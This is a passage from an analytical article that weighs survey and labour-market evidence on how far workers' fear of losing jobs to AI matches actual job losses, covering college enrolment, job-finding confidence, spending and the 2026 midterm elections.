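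Gallup found that the gap in acute worry between frequent AI users and other workers was widest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points. In most of its surveys, frequent users were more than twice as likely as other workers to be acutely worried. If that was also true in 2024, fewer than 14% of frequent users were acutely worried that year.

However, fear of AI doesn't simply increase with use across society. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026), a poll for the Groundwork Collaborative, a left-leaning policy group, found that use was concentrated among graduates, office workers and people with high incomes. About half of workers earning $100,000 or more used AI at least a few times a month. A European Commission survey cited in The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026) found that fear of displacement was greatest among younger, poorer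 and less educated workers. The two surveys cover different continents, but people who use AI less could plausibly fear it more because workers with no savings have more to lose from a dismissal, even if it is less likely.

Hartley and colleagues also checked whether the fears had come true, using difference-in-differences to compare occupations before and after ChatGPT's release. Where predicted use of AI was 10 percentage points higher, job advertisements fell by an extra 2.7%, and the share of workers who became unemployed each month rose by an extra 0.14 percentage points, from a base of about 1.1%. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. The economists concluded that anxiety far exceeded any job losses visible in the data.

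The results rule out mass displacement up to 2025, but not serious harm. They are consistent with an 8% fall in advertisements, or a rise of 0.37 percentage points in the monthly rate of job loss, which would mean about a third more workers becoming unemployed. When the economists used exposure scores from Anthropic, they found a significant 11% fall in advertisements. They distrust this result because those scores depend partly on how much people already use AI, and struggling employers may push their staff hardest to use it. They didn't look separately at workers in their early twenties, the group in which other economists had found a decline.

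### How many workers say AI cost them a job

Dixon's survey of 1,250 American workers in summer 2026 asked about gains from AI as well as losses. The answers come from Dixon's own account, *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?*

| Since 2023, because of AI | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Lost a job | about 3% | about 95% |
| Found a job that did not exist before AI | about 6% | about 90% |
| Received a promotion or advancement | about 9% | about 88% |

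Dixon, who describes himself as an AI pessimist, was surprised that so few people had lost a job. Three times as many credited AI with a promotion. But the comparison is biased towards gains, because a survey of people with jobs includes nearly everyone who was promoted and only some of those who were dismissed. A promotion also changes most people's lives less than a dismissal does.

The 3% represents about 38 people. Chance alone gives it a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, so the true share of employed people who would say yes could be from 2% to 4%. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), from the blog SmarterArticles, multiplies 3% by the 163.2 million Americans in work to get 4.9 million people, which it notes is more than forty times the number of job cuts employers attributed to AI from January to September 2026.

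That comparison covers three and a half years of losses but only nine months of announcements. A fairer one uses the 208,000 layoffs that employers attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, and the survey's figure is still about 24 times higher. Most layoffs are never included in the count of announced cuts, so part of the difference may be real losses that the count misses. But surveys also tend to exaggerate how common rare events are. If one in every hundred workers who had not lost a job to AI ticked "yes" by mistake, they would account for 12 of the 38 "yes" answers.

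Honest answers may be wrong too, since people often have to guess why they lost a job. SmarterArticles cites a Gallup survey from February 2026 in which only 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the primary reason. It also cites a ResumeGenius survey in which 53% of laid-off workers believed that AI or automation had contributed, but only 22% said their employer had confirmed it. ResumeGenius used an opt-in online panel, which is less reliable than Gallup's method, but much of the difference must come from asking about any contribution instead of the main reason. In Verasight's small 2025 survey of people who had recently lost a job, 4% thought AI had replaced their role outright and 9% thought it had reduced the need for their role.

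### Why people expect job losses for others

In 2026, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, 27% of workers worried that technology would make their own job obsolete, and about 3% said they had already lost a job to AI. The difference between the first two figures, the personal–societal gap, can look like denial, as if people thought everyone's job was at risk except their own.

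Most of the gap between expecting AI to reduce jobs and worrying about one's own may just be arithmetic. If 100 workers all believe that AI will eliminate 10 of their jobs, but have no idea whose, all 100 would tell a pollster that they expect fewer jobs. Each would also put their own chance of losing a job at 10%, and might reasonably say they weren't worried. If they all said so, the gap would be 100 points without anyone being inconsistent. People also know that some jobs are safer than others, so a nurse can expect accountants to lose work but not nurses, and be right about both.

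Hartley and colleagues' data suggest that many workers do think this way. Workers who did not use AI in their jobs gave an average chance of 18% of losing them to it, which sounds high. But 53% of these workers gave a chance below 5%. For the average to reach 18%, the other 47% must have averaged between about 33% and 38%:

(18 − 0.53 × 5) / 0.47 ≈ 33

18 / 0.47 ≈ 38

The first line is calculated as if everyone in the 53% answered 5%, and the second as if they all answered zero. The average of 18% therefore represents almost none of these workers. Most saw little danger, while a large minority thought they had about a one-in-three chance of losing their job.

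Workers seem only slightly too optimistic about their overall risk of losing a job. Hartley and colleagues report that in 2024 American workers gave themselves a 13% chance of losing their job for any reason within a year, while the actual rate was 16%.

People may be too pessimistic about AI in particular. In October 2026, Americans put their chance of losing their job within a year, for any reason, at 13.9%. At the same rate, the chance over two years would be 1 − (1 − 0.139)², or about 26%. The average worker in the survey by Hartley and colleagues put the chance of losing a job to AI alone over two years at 20%. That would make AI responsible for about three-quarters of expected job losses. Employers had attributed only about 1% of layoffs to AI. Perhaps people give higher estimates when an interviewer asks only about one frightening cause.

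Pew Research Center's *Younger adults are more wary of AI's potential impact on society* allows a fairer comparison because the same people answered both questions in February 2026. However, the questions covered AI's effects in general, not just jobs.

| Age | Expected a negative effect on society over 20 years | Expected a negative effect on themselves | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 48% | 37% | 11 points |
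| 30–49 | 39% | 30% | 9 points |
| 50 and over | 37% | 28% | 9 points |

The gap here is about 10 points, compared with 44 between Pew's 71% and Gallup's 27%, so much of the larger gap may come from comparing different questions. Young adults were also gloomier than older people about both their own prospects and society's, as we would expect if they think they are the most likely to be harmed.

People's sources of information could explain the remaining gap. A worker knows from experience which parts of her job a machine would do badly, but she knows about other people's jobs mainly from the news. A similar gap appears when pollsters don't mention AI. In October 2026, Americans put the chance that national unemployment would be higher in a year at 45.3%, the highest figure since April 2020, while their estimate of their own chance of losing a job was slightly below its average for the past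 year. Unemployment can rise without most people losing their jobs, so the two percentages shouldn't match. But if people had based both answers on their own experience, the first would be unlikely to be near a six-year high while the second was lower than usual.

### Enrolment in computer science

Worry about job losses can change what people do even if the losses never come, and the clearest sign of this so far is in American college enrolment. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that enrolment in computer and information science fell in autumn 2026 by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students. Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%, and enrolment in four-year health programmes rose by 6.2%.

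This was the second year of decline after a long boom. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) reports that enrolment in four-year computer science programmes rose from 148,886 in 2018 to 232,539 in 2024, then fell to 206,442 in 2025. If the 12.4% fall applies to the same programmes, about 181,000 students remained in 2026. That would still be about a fifth more than in 2018, so part of the decline may be a return to normal.

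Enrolment was still growing in 2023 and 2024, after public concern about AI had jumped. This is limited evidence against AI as a cause, because most students in a four-year programme chose it in earlier years. If new students make up a quarter of the total, an 11% fall in enrolment in one year would require a 44% fall in new students, unless some existing students also left. MarketWatch describes both changes, reporting that many high-school students decided AI would eventually do much of the coding, and that a student who started at Neumont, a small technology college in Utah, in 2023 recalled about half of her class dropping out within three terms.

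That student, Damia Sargent, finished her degree in 2026 and was working as a cashier at a fast-food restaurant in Texas while looking for work as a web developer. She had $96,000 of student debt. Anyone who hears a story like hers has a good reason to avoid computer science, even without a forecast about AI. Technology companies were laying people off and hiring few junior workers, partly because they had hired too many people during the pandemic. Computing also lost students for several years after the dot-com crash of 2000, before AI was a threat to these jobs.

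For undergraduates, the link to AI is plausible and probably substantial, since total enrolment was steady and the fall was concentrated in a subject that AI is known to affect. But the enrolment figures don't record students' reasons, so they can't be used to separate fear of AI from the weak job market in technology.

The link is weaker for graduate students. *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the number of new full-time graduate students fell by about 10% in 2025 in science, engineering and health fields, most of which AI threatens much less than programming. *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (The EDU Ledger, 2026) cites affordability problems, limits on federal loans to graduate students, and uncertainty about AI in technology subjects.

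If students have overreacted, they may be giving up good careers. Neumont's chief executive, Aaron Reed, thinks falling enrolment could eventually cause a shortage of qualified graduates, which would improve their job prospects. He has an interest in recruiting students, but his argument is sound as long as employers still want beginners in four years.

### Confidence about finding another job

Every month, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks roughly 1,300 heads of household how likely they would be to find a job within three months if they lost their current one. The average answer was 46% in September 2026, according to Brown and Rothschild. They suggested that fear of AI might be shaking confidence, but the survey question doesn't mention AI. The average was highest in June 2019, at 63.7%, and lowest in December 2025, at 43.1%, according to CEIC's *United States Survey of Consumer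 Expectations*.

Two patterns suggest that the link to AI is weak. First, confidence did not fall as fear of AI grew. The New York Fed's *Medium-Term Inflation Expectations Tick Down; Unemployment Expectations Deteriorate* (2026) puts confidence at 45.4% in August 2026, almost exactly its average over the previous 12 months. Over roughly the same year, the share of workers who told Gallup they feared technology would make their job obsolete rose from 20% to 27%. EconoTimes' *U.S. Inflation Expectations Hold at 3.9% as Job Concerns Grow* (2026) reports that confidence had risen to 46.5% by October, its highest level since November 2025.

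Second, people who feared AI should have been the ones growing gloomier. Between September and October the expected chance of higher unemployment rose by 1.4 percentage points, and people without college degrees, whose work is on average less exposed to AI, accounted for the increase. The August increase was spread across education groups. *NY Fed survey finds Americans more worried over future jobless levels* (Derby, 2026) attributes the country's sour mood to inflation, tariffs and war in the Middle East, and doesn't mention AI.

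Low confidence about finding a new job also matches the state of the job market. Employers were hiring only about 3.4% of their workforce a month, so a laid-off worker could expect a long search whether or not AI was involved. If AI has slowed hiring, the low confidence partly reflects an effect AI has already had. To separate that part from the rest, a survey would have to ask people why they expected a long search.

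### Saving and retraining

Someone who expects to lose her job may put off buying a car. Hartley and colleagues cite several studies in which workers changed their spending when they thought a layoff was likely. If fear of AI has the same effect, it could reduce spending and lead to job losses among shop workers and car makers, even if the feared layoffs never came.

There is no direct evidence that fear of losing work to AI has made people cut their spending. The New York Fed's October survey suggests otherwise. Households expected their spending to grow by 5.3% over the next year and their income by 3%. They also expected prices to rise by 3.9%, so much of the extra spending would go on higher bills. Still, people who were cutting back for fear of unemployment would be unlikely to plan for their spending to grow faster than their income.

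Worry itself can be harmful. Hartley and colleagues mention a proposed psychiatric condition, "AI Replacement Dysfunction", whose symptoms include anxiety, depression and fear of becoming irrelevant. The proposal doesn't show how common the condition is, and people who have already been dismissed may have similar symptoms.

Cost and lack of time may keep worried workers from retraining. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Workers Are Worried Their Skills Won't Keep Up* (2026) describes a survey by the testing company ETS and The Harris Poll in which 58% feared becoming obsolete because they lacked the right skills. That is about twice Gallup's figure for fear of technology, but skills can become outdated for many reasons besides AI. In the same survey, 68% said the cost of learning new skills was hard to cover and 63% struggled to find the time. ETS sells tests and has an interest in such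 findings, though the obstacles are believable.

College enrolment gives no sign of a rush to retrain. Among students over 24, it was stable or rising in autumn 2026, but growing more slowly than a year earlier. Community colleges, where many adults go to learn a trade, had 1.2% more undergraduates. Some workers may be taking short online courses that these figures miss. But in Golin and Rauh's experiment, telling people about automation changed the policies they supported without changing their plans to protect themselves. The evidence that fear of AI leads to retraining is therefore very weak, except among young people who haven't yet chosen a career.

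### The November 2026 midterm elections

If worry about AI and jobs had decided many votes, it should have appeared among voters' most important issues. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy. That left about 3 in 10 for all other issues combined, including immigration and healthcare. Some who chose the economy may have been thinking of AI, but the price of petrol and groceries, which worried most voters, is a simpler explanation.

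The Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. The result is not evidence that people voted on the issue of AI, because inflation was high and the public did not clearly trust either party more on AI.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed the construction of data centres in their communities. The connection to AI is much stronger here, since the AI boom is the main reason companies are building so many, but the connection to fear for jobs is no stronger, because people object to data centres for their noise, use of land and water, and effect on electricity bills. Blocking a data centre would not protect a local bookkeeper from software running in another state, and the area would lose some construction jobs, one of the few kinds of work that economists credit AI with creating in large numbers.
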